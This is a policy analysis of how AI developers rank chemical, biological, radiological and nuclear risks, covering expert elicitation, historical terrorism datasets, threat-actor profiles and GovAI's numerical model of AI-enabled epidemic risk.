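Anthropic later chose the same two weapon classes, but only because of materials, whereas OpenAI had also cited secrecy. The difference matters if a government helps with testing, because officials with access to secret information could remove much of OpenAI's difficulty, but a would-be bomb maker would still lack the materials.

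Anthropic already gets some of this help from the US Department of Energy. The department oversees the country's nuclear weapons laboratories, so its staff can recognise dangerous answers that a company's own employees might miss.

Anthropic describes that work as covering nuclear weapons. The materials argument applies less well to radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, so the material barrier is lower than for a bomb. They would also probably do less harm, which may be reason enough to rank them below a pandemic, but Anthropic's stated reason for setting them aside was access to materials, not severity.

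In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed legal duties for developers in four risk categories. The first is "biological weapons", a narrower label than in Anthropic's own policy, which covers chemical and biological weapons together.

### Known weapons and novel ones

Within biology, a developer still has to choose whether to defend first against known weapons, which more people could attempt to make, or novel ones, which could do far more damage.

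In February Anthropic rated the risk from novel weapons "low", with substantial uncertainty. This was higher than its rating for known weapons, even though it considered the sequence of events leading to a novel weapon highly unlikely. Yet its strongest classifiers targeted known weapons, and its only measure against novel ones was to keep monitoring what the models could do.

This was less contradictory than it sounds, because Anthropic judged that its best model at the time could not yet help much with novel weapons. It also admitted that it had not yet worked out in detail which kinds of AI help would matter most for such weapons, which made it hard to design a filter.

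By August Anthropic had put numbers on the steps. The commentator thezvi reports these ranges from its August risk report:

| Step towards a catastrophe with a novel weapon | Anthropic's estimate |
|---|---|
| A given threat actor makes an attempt | 1 to 10% |
| The attempt produces something much worse than COVID-19 | 1 to 10% |
| Someone then uses the weapon or releases it by accident, within a decade | 5 to 20% |

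Multiplying the highest figures gives 1 in 500 for each threat actor, and multiplying the lowest gives 1 in 200,000. Anthropic's overall estimates range from 1 in 50 to 1 in 20,000 per decade. Both are exactly ten times the figure for a single actor, as they would be if there were ten threat actors, each making at most one attempt. thezvi asks how many actors Anthropic assumes and how many attempts each could make. Thirty such actors would raise the highest estimate to about 6 per cent per decade.

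The range is wide enough to change how urgent the problem looks. Anthropic expects damage at least ten times that of COVID-19, or roughly 100 million deaths. If the chance of such an event is 1 in 50 per decade, the expected toll is about 200,000 deaths a year. If it is 1 in 20,000, the expected toll is 500 a year, equivalent to two or three chemical attacks that each kill 200 people. Even the low estimate would justify serious effort, since chemical terrorism has not killed that many people year after year. But these figures cover the whole threat, only part of which would be due to AI.

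thezvi distrusts the argument that a catastrophe is unlikely because it needs several unlikely events. There are only three steps, he points out, and Anthropic itself thinks the first is probably happening already. Anthropic does cite credible evidence of secret weapons programmes. Anthropic also quotes the US intelligence community's 2026 threat assessment, which judged that several states probably maintain active offensive biological and chemical programmes. Still, a state can run a weapons programme without trying to make something far worse than COVID-19, so a low figure for the first step is not absurd.

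His objection to the second step is harder to answer. The chance that an attempt succeeds depends on how much help AI gives, so a developer cannot treat that chance as fixed when arguing that its model adds little risk. The estimate also goes out of date with each more capable model. For the third step, thezvi considers 5 to 20 per cent far too low, especially for accidental release, which has historical precedents.

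Thezvi also doubts that the line between known and novel weapons is as useful as Anthropic supposes. Anthropic assumes that AI changes little for a well-resourced group seeking a known weapon, because such a group could make one anyway. He replies that making the work much easier still matters. A group that could succeed in five years at great expense might never start, but it might well go ahead if the job took a small team one year.

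### The case against a narrow focus

In a February 2026 TIME article, Hersman and Nelson welcome companies' attention to pandemics. But they complain that developers and their advisers are preoccupied with one scenario, a lone terrorist with a virus, and give much less attention to everything else.

Their most important point is that testing whether a model can help with one kind of weapon provides little evidence about other kinds. Making and using a chemical weapon, an improvised explosive or a biological agent that does not spread involves different technical steps from making and using a virus. Yet some companies publish tests of whether their models could help to cause a pandemic without giving details about chemical or explosive attacks. OpenAI's use of biological results as its indicator for the whole chemical and biological category is open to this objection. The reasoning also applies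 to toxins, the poisons that living things produce, and to radiological weapons, although Hersman and Nelson discuss neither in detail.

They also think developers have the wrong attacker in mind. Safeguards designed to stop a novice who needs months of guidance may not stop a terrorist group that divides the work among its members, or a state that already has scientists. Such attackers may want help with one difficult problem or with hiding what they are doing, and a group can replace a member who fails.

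Hersman and Nelson add that smaller attacks could serve as a warning. Someone who explores a chemical or explosive attack with AI today "may be rehearsing for a biological attack tomorrow", and a developer whose systems react only to signs of a pandemic will miss that person. Anthropic concentrates on preventing biological attacks partly because it expects little warning of them. Hersman and Nelson reply that those who also watch for lesser threats may get more warning.

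One could strengthen their case by comparing what additional work on each risk would achieve. Even if a pandemic is the greatest danger, a company that already has ten good safeguards against it might reduce the risk only slightly by adding an eleventh. But a first serious test of chemical capabilities might reveal a gap that takes little work to close. A developer can therefore agree that biology is the largest risk and still be wrong to devote almost all its effort to it.

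Their case is weaker on likelihood. They call for more attention to "more probable" threats but offer no estimates, and a more probable threat can still have a much lower expected death toll. They also cite no example of an attacker who moved from chemical or explosive weapons to a disease, so the rehearsal argument is a plausible guess. They do explain that figures are scarce because companies lack the classified intelligence about attackers, while governments lack what the companies know about their models and suspicious users.

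### How far Anthropic's answer goes

Anthropic had already conceded part of this argument in September 2025. It said that its testing focused on non-experts, but that this was "far from the only scenario" in which AI could contribute to biological risk. It acknowledged that governments know more about the plans and intentions of threat actors, and it called for public-private partnerships, which are also Hersman and Nelson's main remedy. At the time, it was working with government testing bodies in the United States and Britain.

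Anthropic's account of novel weapons covers organised programmes, including secret ones, so the criticism that developers ignore states is too strong for its analysis. The criticism describes the company's safeguards more fairly, since they exclude state programmes that target the company directly.

*Section 2*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's assessment of its model Claude Mythos Preview, reports that two experts in defence against chemical weapons probed the model. Like the biology experts, they found it a useful force multiplier that could not produce novel insights. Anthropic kept its monitoring and its blocking classifiers for high-priority chemical content. Two experts' opinions are weak evidence about a whole class of weapons, but a model that blocks dangerous chemical requests does not fit Hersman and Nelson's description of a door left wide open.

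Anthropic's general defence of concentrating on a few risks is persuasive for safeguards but much less so for test results. A company that has learned to build and test a classifier for biology can train another for chemistry, but its test results for biology do not carry over in the same way.

Anthropic can defend putting pandemics first on expected-harm grounds, but Hersman and Nelson are still right that a biological test cannot replace a chemical one. Separate chemical tests with published results would address much of their criticism without changing the order of priorities. These tests would not cover toxins or radiological weapons. The expected-harm argument is a reason to spend less on those threats, but not to stop checking for them.

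### How experts give their views, and how they go wrong

Interviews are one way developers consult experts. A specialist can explain a bottleneck at length and discuss sensitive details in private, but each interview gives the developer only one person's view. thezvi notes that in another part of Anthropic's August report, the estimate that AI had sped up robotics research by 10 per cent came from a single interviewee.

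Workshops let experts challenge one another. Anthropic drew on one that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, organised for this purpose, and also consulted Deloitte and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. But a confident or senior speaker can sway the other participants towards one view, and the written summary may hide disagreement. Anthropic published its conclusions from these consultations but did not say how many experts dissented.

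*Structured elicitation* is meant to prevent this. The organisers define the event and the period exactly, then ask each expert privately for a probability. They show the group the range of answers and the reasons for them, and each expert can then revise their answer privately. The result is still opinion, but readers can see how widely the experts differ. The organisers can also check the forecasts against events later, though this is difficult here because the events are so rare.

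No procedure can correct for a badly chosen panel of experts. A panel made up mostly of biosecurity specialists, who have spent their careers thinking about disease, will probably find biological pathways more worrying than a panel of chemists would. Deloitte and SecureBio also helped develop or grade Anthropic's tests, so a mistaken assumption they made could affect both the threat model and the evidence for it. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a post on the forum LessWrong, urges Anthropic to use more human-run evaluations and to commission independent risk assessments.

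Even a well-chosen panel can mistake a vivid pathway for a likely one, because of what psychologists call the *availability heuristic*. Hersman and Nelson describe how, in 2023, the former UN weapons inspector Rocco Casagrande took a sealed container of test tubes to a meeting with officials beside the White House. The tubes held ingredients that could cause a deadly pandemic if assembled properly, and a chatbot had given him the recipe. The demonstration was an effective way to show that AI could lower a barrier, but it could not show how many people would try or how many of those would manage the assembly. Anyone who saw the tubes would still probably remember them when asked to estimate a probability.

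Vivid scenarios distort estimates of how likely an attack is more than estimates of how much damage it would do, since COVID-19 left good records of how much damage a pandemic does. One remedy is to have experts start from the historical rate of each kind of attack and explain any departure from it. Anthropic's check against history does roughly this.

Relying too much on history causes the opposite error. *Dark Speculation* (2025) calls this the Lucretius problem, the tendency to infer future risks only from past experience. An assessor who does this will give almost no weight to an attack that has never happened. The paper proposes systematically writing and refining catastrophic scenarios, then estimating their likelihood and damage as an insurance underwriter would. The scenarios widen the list of possibilities, and the estimates are supposed to keep assessors from treating a persuasive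 scenario as evidence.

That safeguard is necessary because people often find a detailed story more probable than a vague one, an error known as the *conjunction fallacy*. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in the coming year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then break off. The second group gave the higher probability, but a break that follows an invasion can't be more probable than a break for any reason.

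Because threat models have to be detailed, an assessor can mistake the probability of one scenario for the probability of any biological attack. Anthropic, for example, needs a detailed picture of its non-expert attacker to design its classifiers. Each detail makes that attacker easier to imagine but excludes others, such as an expert who asks two questions. An assessor who makes this mistake will overlook the others, even if the scenario itself seems more likely than it is.

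Breaking a pathway into steps and multiplying their probabilities guards against the conjunction fallacy, but it can make the estimate too low. To get the right total, the assessor must estimate each step's probability assuming that the earlier steps have succeeded, then add up the results for all the routes. Experts can check themselves by estimating the probability of the whole event separately. If an expert puts it at 1 in 100 per decade but the steps multiply to 1 in 10,000, either the expert has left some routes out of the calculation or a convincing story has inflated the overall estimate, and the organisers can ask more questions about both.

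## What past attacks show about who might try

An expert who starts from the historical rate of attacks needs to know who carried them out. Researchers use case histories to work out what each known attacker or plotter wanted, what money, people and facilities they had, and how far they got with the skills they had.

Few past plotters attempted the exact pathways that worry developers today, so researchers also have to guess what people would have done with better means. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, asks whether each past plotter would plausibly have pursued a weapon able to start an epidemic if they could have. He counts 13 people or groups who pursued biological agents between 1993 and 2024, about half of whom seem to have had a science or engineering degree. He also draws on a database compiled by Rose Hadshar, which yielded about two graduates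 who might have switched to an epidemic weapon. GovAI's numerical risk model uses that judgment as an input. With only two cases, ruling out one person would halve the count.

### Three cases

Aum Shinrikyo, an apocalyptic Japanese cult, tried several times to make biological weapons in the early 1990s, failed, and turned to chemical ones. Its 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway killed more than a dozen people and injured thousands. Righetti estimates that the cult spent about $60 million on weapons of mass destruction, out of total wealth of $0.5 to $2 billion.

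The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States and made 17 others ill within a few weeks. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist who worked on anthrax for the US Army. Ivins died in 2008, so no court tested the case against him. If the FBI was right, one man with professional training and a job in the right laboratory succeeded with a biological weapon after a rich organisation had failed.

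In the third case, an Islamic State controller in Syria directed a cell in Sydney in 2017. The cell planned a chemical attack, switched to a plan to bomb an aircraft, and returned to the chemical plan when the bomb plot failed. The authorities then stopped it, and nobody died. The cell wanted to kill people and seems to have cared much less about which weapon it used, so counting this simply as a "chemical" plot would overstate how committed the cell was to chemical weapons.

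### What the datasets count

Most scholarship on CBRN terrorism relies on theory or a few famous cases, according to *Pick Your POICN*. The article introduced a dataset meant to correct this, from START, a terrorism research consortium based at the University of Maryland. START had found that earlier collections mostly treated all sources as equally reliable and did little to check whether events had happened. The project page for START's *Profiles of Incidents involving CBRN and Non-state Actors (POICN) database* describes it as covering ideologically motivated attacks, failed attempts, plots and "proto-plots". It held 517 events, starting in 1990.

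START's current event database is larger, with 593 events between 1990 and 2024 (Binder, 2025, *Foundational Datasets*). It includes only deliberate violence, or plans or threats of it, by people acting independently of a state. Of the 593 events, 284 were attacks or attempted attacks, and the other 309 were plots that the authorities broke up or the plotters dropped.

Chemical weapons were involved in 77 per cent of all events, biological weapons in 22 per cent, radiological material in 10 per cent and attempts to get nuclear material in 3 per cent. (Some events involved more than one class.) Of the 284 attacks, 83.5 per cent involved chemical weapons and 9.9 per cent (28 attacks) involved biological weapons. About half of the biological events involved toxins, which do not spread from person to person, and every biological attack since 2011 has used a toxin. The last radiological attack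 was in 2009.

Binder confirms 546 deaths over 35 years, fewer than two per attack, although 28 attacks have too little public information for a death count. The record supports Hersman and Nelson's view that chemical attacks are more probable than biological ones, but it also shows that most chemical attacks have been small.

The events are too clustered to give a steady rate. Attacks have surged three times, with Aum Shinrikyo in the early 1990s, al-Qaeda in Iraq in 2007, and the Islamic State from 2014 to 2017, not counting 1998, when China reported 22 events by a single group. At least 43 per cent of all attacks took place during an active insurgency. Binder thinks researchers have been wrong for decades to group insurgents with terrorists, because insurgents often have more resources and a more stable base. Insurgents have shown very little interest in biological, radiological or nuclear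 weapons, so their record matters mostly for how a developer ranks chemical weapons.

START's event database leaves out purely criminal attacks, so it understates the share of attacks carried out by individuals. Formal groups account for 64 per cent of the ideological events and individuals for only 14 per cent. In a separate trial database of 71 criminal events, mostly from 2014 to 2023, individuals account for 87 per cent. Those 71 events caused at least 64 deaths and 3,180 injuries. START also keeps a database of individual attackers, ideological and criminal, going back to 1932. Twelve of them, acting alone, each killed five or more people, for a total of 203 deaths. All twelve had criminal motives, so a developer who studied only terrorism would miss them. Only one was known to have an advanced education.

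### The actors that developers assume

Developers' threat models use roughly five types of attacker. The table's skill and money figures come from Righetti, who puts the lone novice and the small group in one class.

| Actor | Skill and resources | Historical example | Nearest developer threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice alone | At most a first degree; $10,000 to $1 million | Most lone plotters | Anthropic's CB-1, OpenAI's High |
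| Small group | Up to five such people | The Sydney cell | As above |
| Trained insider | A relevant doctorate, perhaps access to an institution's laboratory; $10,000 to $1 million | The suspect in the 2001 letters | OpenAI's Critical, if the threat is new |
| Well-resourced team | Up to tens of specialists; $1 million to $100 million | Aum Shinrikyo | Anthropic's CB-2, if the weapon is novel |
| State programme | From about $30 million (South Africa) to $35 billion (Soviet Union) | Rhodesia, which killed hundreds of African nationalists in the 1970s | As above |

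These thresholds do not cover trained insiders well. Binder finds that sophisticated biological attempts are extremely uncommon and that the only ones were crimes involving insiders. Yet the thresholds for known weapons concern people with basic training, and those for experts concern new weapons, so neither covers an expert who wants a known weapon. Such an expert needs less help from a model, which is a fair reason to worry less about uplift, but may also be closer to success than any novice.

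START's datasets exclude state programmes by design, so they don't help judge how likely a state is to try. They are more useful for assessing novices. Binder concludes that non-state actors generally lack significant chemical or biological skills, though there is no public information on the education of 393 of the 541 people in the database of individuals.

### A finer description of the attacker

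Labels such as "novice" and "well-resourced" are imprecise. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, June 2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University, compares how twelve developers describe the people they worry about. As of April 2026, Amazon referred to "a non-subject matter expert" and Google DeepMind to "low to medium resourced actors", without saying what separates low from medium. Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia described no CBRN actor.

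This makes test results hard to interpret. If one company gives its model to undergraduates for two days and another gives the same model to biologists for three months, the two could report very different uplift and both be right, because they measured from different starting points. Zhang argues that a result means little unless the tester says which attacker the participants stand for. Several companies also promise realistic tests, but nobody can check whether a test realistically represents an attacker the company has not described.

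Zhang therefore proposes describing every attacker by six attributes, each divided into four or five tiers:

| Attribute | Lowest tier | Highest tier |
|---|---|---|
| Skill with AI systems | Uses ordinary interfaces | Extends what the field thinks possible |
| Prior knowledge of the weapon's field | None of relevance | Intuitive mastery |
| Organisation | One person or a small cluster | An institution of 100 or more |
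| Facilities already available | Public resources | Large, lasting facilities |
| Money | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million |
| Time | Under a day | Over six months |

One worked example is a radicalised graduate researcher in microbiology who acts alone, with little money, several months to spend and access to a university laboratory. This person already knows the field, so a quiz on biological facts would reveal little about how much a model helps them. Zhang suggests testing the model's help with planning instead, using participants with real expertise. Evaluators could not tell from a vague phrase such as "moderately capable actor" which of these tests to use.

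Developers would publish such profiles in their safety frameworks before testing, much as medical researchers register a trial's design in advance. They would then explain in each model's documentation how the tests matched the profiles, and outside auditors would check those explanations.

The tiers are still not easy to apply. Zhang describes the graduate researcher as having little experience of AI beyond consumer products, which fits the lowest tier for that attribute, but codes them one tier higher, as someone who runs their own models. The six attributes also allow 12,500 combinations, so a developer would have to choose a handful of profiles to test.

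That choice depends on likelihood, but the taxonomy leaves out intent. It covers only what an attacker could do, so two people with identical profiles could differ completely in whether they want to kill anyone. Past cases do inform its money tiers, which draw on forty jihadist plots in Western Europe, nearly all costing under $50,000, and use Aum Shinrikyo's chemical programme, at about $69 million, as an anchor for the top. Zhang admits that evidence on expensive plots is sparse.

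### Low intent or high barriers?

*CBRN Terrorism*, a threat assessment, describes how many analysts after the Cold War thought that mass-casualty attacks with unconventional weapons were inevitable and imminent. They were wrong, at least about the timing. CBRN events have generally declined since about 2000, and no year since 2017 has had more than ten. No known terrorist attack has started an epidemic.

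One explanation is that hardly anyone wants to carry out such an attack. Righetti sets out the case for this from the literature and his interviews. Most terrorists want attention for a cause, which killing as many people as possible may not serve, and bombs and guns are easier to use. A disease that spreads may also kill the attacker's own supporters, and al-Qaeda and the Islamic State directed their scientists towards weapons that do not spread.

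The opposing explanation is that some people want to carry out such attacks but can't. *Non-State actors' pursuit of CBRN weapons* (2016) identifies six types of group as potential users and attributes the gap between what is theoretically possible and what happens to technical barriers. Righetti calls technical difficulty the most common explanation for the absence of epidemic terrorism. Some of the experts he interviewed think Aum Shinrikyo or the American serial bomber Ted Kaczynski might have pursued a virus if modern biology had been available to them. Someone acting alone, as Kaczynski did, also has fewer supporters whom an epidemic might harm.

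START's figures suggest that the reason attacks are rare differs by weapon. Roughly half of the events involving chemical weapons reached an attack or an attempted one, compared with about a fifth of those involving biological weapons. The gap would be consistent with biological weapons being harder to make, though police may also break up biological plots sooner. High barriers are a weaker explanation for the rarity of chemical attacks. If criminals without advanced education can kill five or more people with weapons in these classes, ideological attackers could probably do so more often than they have, so their restraint looks more like a lack of interest.

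Abandoned plots might help to separate the two explanations, because a person who starts and gives up had some intent. Binder knows of 32, and in 12 of them the plotters moved on to a conventional plot. Those plotters still wanted to cause harm, so something about the CBRN weapon put them off, perhaps its difficulty. But 32 is a very small sample, and people who briefly consider such a weapon and then buy a gun will seldom appear in any dataset.

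Secrecy hides many other attempts. START uses only public sources, and Binder suspects that the United States dominates the database of individuals because American courts are unusually open. China reported only two events in the whole period besides the 22 it attributed to one group in 1998, which probably reflects what officials chose to announce more than what people attempted. Righetti found about eight public incidents involving one toxin in the United States this century. Some specialists told him that more than ten people a year actually intended to use it, which is more than thirty times the public rate.

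Even a complete record would be consistent with a wide range of probabilities. If the chance of a terrorist epidemic had been 1 in 50 every year since 1990, the chance of seeing none in 35 years would still have been about even. If it had been 1 in 5,000, seeing none would have been almost certain. The record fits both rates, although one is a hundred times the other. It does count against much higher rates, such as 1 in 5 a year.

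The two explanations also overlap, because people are less likely to attempt what they expect to fail at. Righetti compares someone who thinks a weapon would take a year and have a 1 per cent chance of success with someone who expects three months and 20 per cent. The second person is much more likely to start, even if both are equally hateful. The historical record therefore shows low intent partly because the barriers were high. A model that lowered them could increase both the number of attempts and the share that succeed, so a developer who assumed that attempts would stay at their past level would underestimate the added risk. A model might also increase attempts merely by making a project look feasible, even if it was not.

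It is unclear how large the effect would be. News coverage or a successful attack could inspire imitators, and jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than fifteen in the 2010s. But COVID-19 showed the world what a pandemic can do, and it does not seem to have made the Islamic State or al-Qaeda think more about biological weapons. However, the pandemic did not make such weapons easier to build, so it is a poor guide to the effect of an AI model that did.

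## Numerical models of likelihood and harm

An AI model can change how many people attempt an attack, how many of them succeed, and how much damage a success does. A developer who wants to compare pathways has to combine these effects somehow, and the simplest way is to multiply:

*added harm per year = attempts per year × (success rate with AI − success rate without AI) × harm per success*

The term in brackets is the uplift, written as a difference between two probabilities. The result is a form of expected damages that counts only the harm AI adds.

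### A worked example

Take three invented pathways, whose numbers describe no real weapon:

| Pathway | Attempts a year | Success without AI | Success with AI | Deaths per success | Added successes | Added deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 8% | 10% | 50 | One in 25 years | 2 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 5 million | One in 20,000 years | 250 |
| C | 0.005 | 1.8% | 2% | 50 million | One in 100,000 years | 500 |

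For pathway A, raising the chance of success by 2 percentage points across two attempts a year gives 0.04 extra successful attacks a year, or one every 25 years. At 50 deaths per attack, that is 2 extra deaths a year.

The last two columns rank the pathways in opposite orders. A developer would start with A to prevent the most attacks, or with C to prevent the most deaths.

C's lead over B depends on how much AI raises C's success rate. If AI adds only 0.05 percentage points instead of 0.2, C's figure drops from 500 deaths to 125, and B comes first. No realistic experiment could show which estimate is right, because reliably detecting a rise from 1.8 to 2 per cent would take roughly 70,000 people in each group. The choice between B and C therefore rests on a judgment that nobody can check. A's ranking is much more certain, since A would stay behind B even if its figure were a hundred times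 too low.

Expressing uplift as a ratio gives yet another order. AI doubles the success rate for B, and raises it by a quarter for A and a ninth for C. Anthropic reported the result of its planning trial as a ratio, 2.53. This is a natural way to describe a test, but the ratio can't be used to estimate deaths without the starting rate.

The formula also leaves out how dangerous each pathway is without AI. Pathway C causes 4,500 expected deaths a year without AI. If better medical defences halved the deaths from each successful attack, they would save 2,500 lives a year once AI is in use, five times as many as removing AI would. A developer can't provide most of those defences, but a government deciding where to spend money should look at the total expected deaths as well as those AI adds.

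### What the formula leaves out

The formula's most important omission is AI's effect on the number of attempts. It uses the same number with or without AI, but people are more likely to try if they expect to succeed. A fuller version therefore calculates the harm with AI and subtracts the harm without it.

A developer who measured uplift perfectly but ignored AI's effect on the number of attempts could still rank the pathways in the wrong order. Suppose AI also raises attempts at pathway C by a fifth, from 0.005 to 0.006 a year. The added deaths then triple, from 500 to 1,500, because each new attempt has the full 2 per cent chance of success, not just the 0.2 percentage points that AI contributed. If attempts at B double, its added deaths also triple, to 750.

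An AI model could also save lives by keeping a plotter busy on a hopeless biological project. Some plotters who abandon a CBRN weapon move on to a conventional attack, which is usually easier. A full estimate of the AI model's effect would therefore subtract the harm from conventional attacks it prevented.

AI might also increase the harm per success by helping someone obtain a more dangerous weapon. Estimating the risk requires separate success rates for novices, who may gain a lot from a model, and specialists, who may gain little but start much closer to success.

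### GovAI's model of one pathway

Righetti's model for GovAI covers one to five people who are not acting for a state or terrorist organisation, and who make a virus and cause an epidemic, defined as more than 10,000 deaths within three years. He chose this pathway because epidemics can kill more people than most other attacks, and because unskilled individuals could gain the most from AI. He leaves out states, larger groups and weapons that are not contagious, so he treats the result as a lower bound on the biological risk from AI.

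The purpose is to turn a test result into a probability of harm. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a review that finds much of the research on the subject speculative, points out that access to biological knowledge is only one part of the chain. Righetti tries to put numbers on the other parts. He multiplies six parameters, with separate values for three groups of people:

| Parameter | Biology doctorates | Science graduates | Everyone else | Righetti's view of the evidence |
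|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million | High |
| Laboratory success | 20% | 1% | 0.1% | Low |
| Operational success | About 65% | About 26% | About 26% | Medium |
| Would try in a given year | 0.3 per million | 0.03 per million | 0.01 per million | Low |
| Attack becomes an epidemic | 20% | 20% | 20% | Low |
| Deaths if it does | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | High |

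This is the basic formula with its terms broken down. The number of people times the share who would try gives the number of attempts. The two success rates and the chance of an epidemic together give the probability of success, and the last line gives the harm.

**Number of people.** Righetti starts from American degree statistics. He discounts older graduates whose skills may have faded, removes people who could not afford the equipment, and scales the result up to a world total using measures such as the American share of research spending.

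**Laboratory success** is the chance that a person could make a known virus in good conditions, with no police to interfere. Some of the experts Righetti interviewed thought that even a biologist with a doctorate would struggle outside their speciality, while others thought that most novices could manage. He relies partly on *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 46 experts and 22 *superforecasters* (people with a strong record of predicting events). As a rough check, he also looks at error rates in other technical work, such as surgery.

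Righetti estimates that of would-be attackers who try for a month, about a third would continue for three months and only 8 per cent for a year. Yet the survey answers imply that 63 per cent of the successes among science graduates would come from people who worked for at least a year. To raise the overall success rate much, AI would have to help people succeed within the three to six months before most give up, since slightly speeding up the few who persist would add far less.

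**Operational success** covers everything outside the laboratory, including not getting caught. Righetti uses other kinds of crime to set bounds on its probability. Two of 32 plots against American presidents since the Second World War injured the target, which he takes as a lower bound because presidents are heavily protected. Eighteen of 23 sophisticated heists succeeded, which he takes as an upper bound because those thieves had more resources.

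His figures for this parameter are inconsistent. In the text he settles on 50 per cent for people without doctorates, but one table gives 26 per cent and another gives 33 per cent. The summary tables also label the row as the share of people who would be caught or stopped, although he uses it in the calculation as the share who get through.

**Willingness to try.** Righetti bases his estimates mainly on the few past plotters who might have wanted an epidemic weapon and on rates of other rare violence, such as attempts to assassinate a president. His estimate for science graduates is three times the rate based on those plotters alone. He gives the survey less weight because some answers were so high that he suspected people had misread the question. His range for biologists with doctorates is 0.03 to 3 per million.

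Even his central figures may be too high. If they applied to everyone in the model, and not only to people with the ability, between two and three people a year would start work on such a weapon. Either nearly all of these attempts go unnoticed, or the rates are too high for people without the ability.

**Becoming an epidemic.** The 20 per cent estimate, with a range of 10 to 40, is based mainly on private conversations with experts. Righetti withholds some of the reasoning because it is sensitive, so outsiders can check this parameter less than any other.

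Most of the evidence on deaths comes from the severity of natural epidemics since 1600. The average epidemic kills roughly 1 to 4.5 million people, depending on the source. Without the very rare epidemics that kill more than 100 million, the average falls to between 0.4 and 1.1 million, so those rare epidemics account for a large part of the expected harm.

### What the model produces

Righetti ran 100,000 simulations, each drawing values at random from his ranges. His central estimate is a 0.15 per cent chance per year of an epidemic from such an attack, with a 90 per cent range of 0.02 to 1.4 per cent. He puts expected deaths at 2,000 a year, with a range of 146 to 35,000.

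Righetti's figure of 2,000 deaths is the median of the simulations, the value in the middle, whereas an expected toll is their average. A 0.15 per cent chance of 2.5 million deaths gives an expected toll of 3,750. When a few simulations produce enormous death tolls, the average is well above the median. A developer who compared the 2,000 with an average for some other pathway would understate the risk from epidemics.

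He then imagines a future AI system that passes two tests. In one randomised trial, it enables an extra 10 in every 100 science graduates to complete the laboratory work, and in another it helps people write attack plans that expert judges rate as satisfactory. The annual chance of an epidemic would rise to 1.05 per cent (range 0.15 to 12.75), and the toll to 14,000 deaths (1,200 to 305,000). If AI also helped to find more dangerous viruses, the chance would be 1.3 per cent and the toll 52,000.

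In the first of these scenarios, the risk would move from experts to novices. At the starting values, biologists with doctorates make up fewer than one in a thousand of the people in the model but contribute about three-quarters of the risk. With AI, their share of the risk falls to about a fifth, even though Righetti doubles their laboratory success rate, and science graduates contribute about 60 per cent. If Righetti is right, developers should think first about trained insiders when addressing today's risk, and about graduates when addressing the risk AI will add. Anthropic's CB-1 and OpenAI's High threshold are suited to the added risk because they concern people with basic technical training.

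Righetti also assumes that people without doctorates would become twice as willing to try once they knew that AI could help, an effect that the basic formula omits. The doubling is his own judgment, and no experiment supports it. Without the doubling, his central values would give an annual risk of about 0.7 per cent instead of 1.1 per cent.

He leaves the rate of operational success unchanged, although AI that improves attack plans ought to raise it. The few novices who can succeed in a laboratory today are probably unusually capable, and would also be good at avoiding the police. The much larger number who could succeed with AI would be more ordinary, and worse at everything the AI did not help with. He assumes that their lower ability roughly cancels the benefit of better plans. A developer who simply applied today's success rate to everyone AI helps could easily overestimate the danger.

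Most of the uncertainty in the starting estimate comes from two inputs, how many biologists with doctorates would try and how bad the worst epidemics could be. Neither depends on an AI model's abilities, so no capability test will narrow the range much. Changes to the inputs also reinforce one another. If the laboratory success rate for science graduates rose to 10 per cent and nothing else changed, the toll would stay below 10,000 deaths a year. If only the share of them willing to try rose, to one in a million, the toll would stay below 33,000. With both changes, it would exceed 100,000.

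Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and entered their own figures. Righetti chose experts with different published views. They included Rocco Casagrande, whose test tubes had made such an impression in Washington, and Kathleen Vogel, author of the book *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* As a group, the reviewers put the risk at 0.1 per cent without the AI system and 0.6 per cent with it, close to Righetti's own estimates. (The Righetti abstract on GovAI's website gives these lower numbers as the author's conclusion.)

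This agreement is less reassuring because the reviewers had read a draft with Righetti's figures and reasons before they answered, and people tend to stay near a number they have just seen. Even so, some reviewers gave ranges for the same parameter that did not overlap.

Righetti says that both AI scenarios would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm, since 12,000 extra deaths a year amount to about $100 billion in harm at the value the US government places on a life. But that definition concerns the size of an outcome, not its expected toll, so an epidemic that killed 10,000 people would count as severe however unlikely it was. His estimate is more useful for deciding how much protection the risk deserves, which OpenAI's criteria leave until later. He thinks the added risk would justify targeted safeguards, but that governments should weigh it against other public health priorities.

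### Asking experts for the total

Williams and colleagues instead asked experts for the overall probability, without prescribing the steps, in the same survey that supplied some of Righetti's inputs. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, calls it the largest survey ever of expert views on how language models might enable the use of biological weapons. Of the 46 experts, 59 per cent had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, 24 per cent in biosecurity only and 17 per cent in laboratory biology only.

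The institute describes the central question as the annual risk in 2028 of "a human-caused epidemic (causing >100,000 deaths)". Participants first gave an unconditional estimate. They then considered thirteen scenarios in which AI achieved a particular result in early 2026, and said how each would change their answer. The expert medians included:

| Condition | Annual risk |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
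| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make a known virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with strong safeguards | 0.4% |

The superforecasters gave similar answers on the capability scenarios. A rise of 1.2 percentage points in the annual chance of an epidemic that kills at least 100,000 people adds at least 1,200 expected deaths a year.

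The survey's 0.3 per cent does not confirm Righetti's 0.15, because the survey asked about a death toll ten times higher and did not restrict the cause to lone attackers. The two studies also share an author, and the model takes some of its inputs from the survey.

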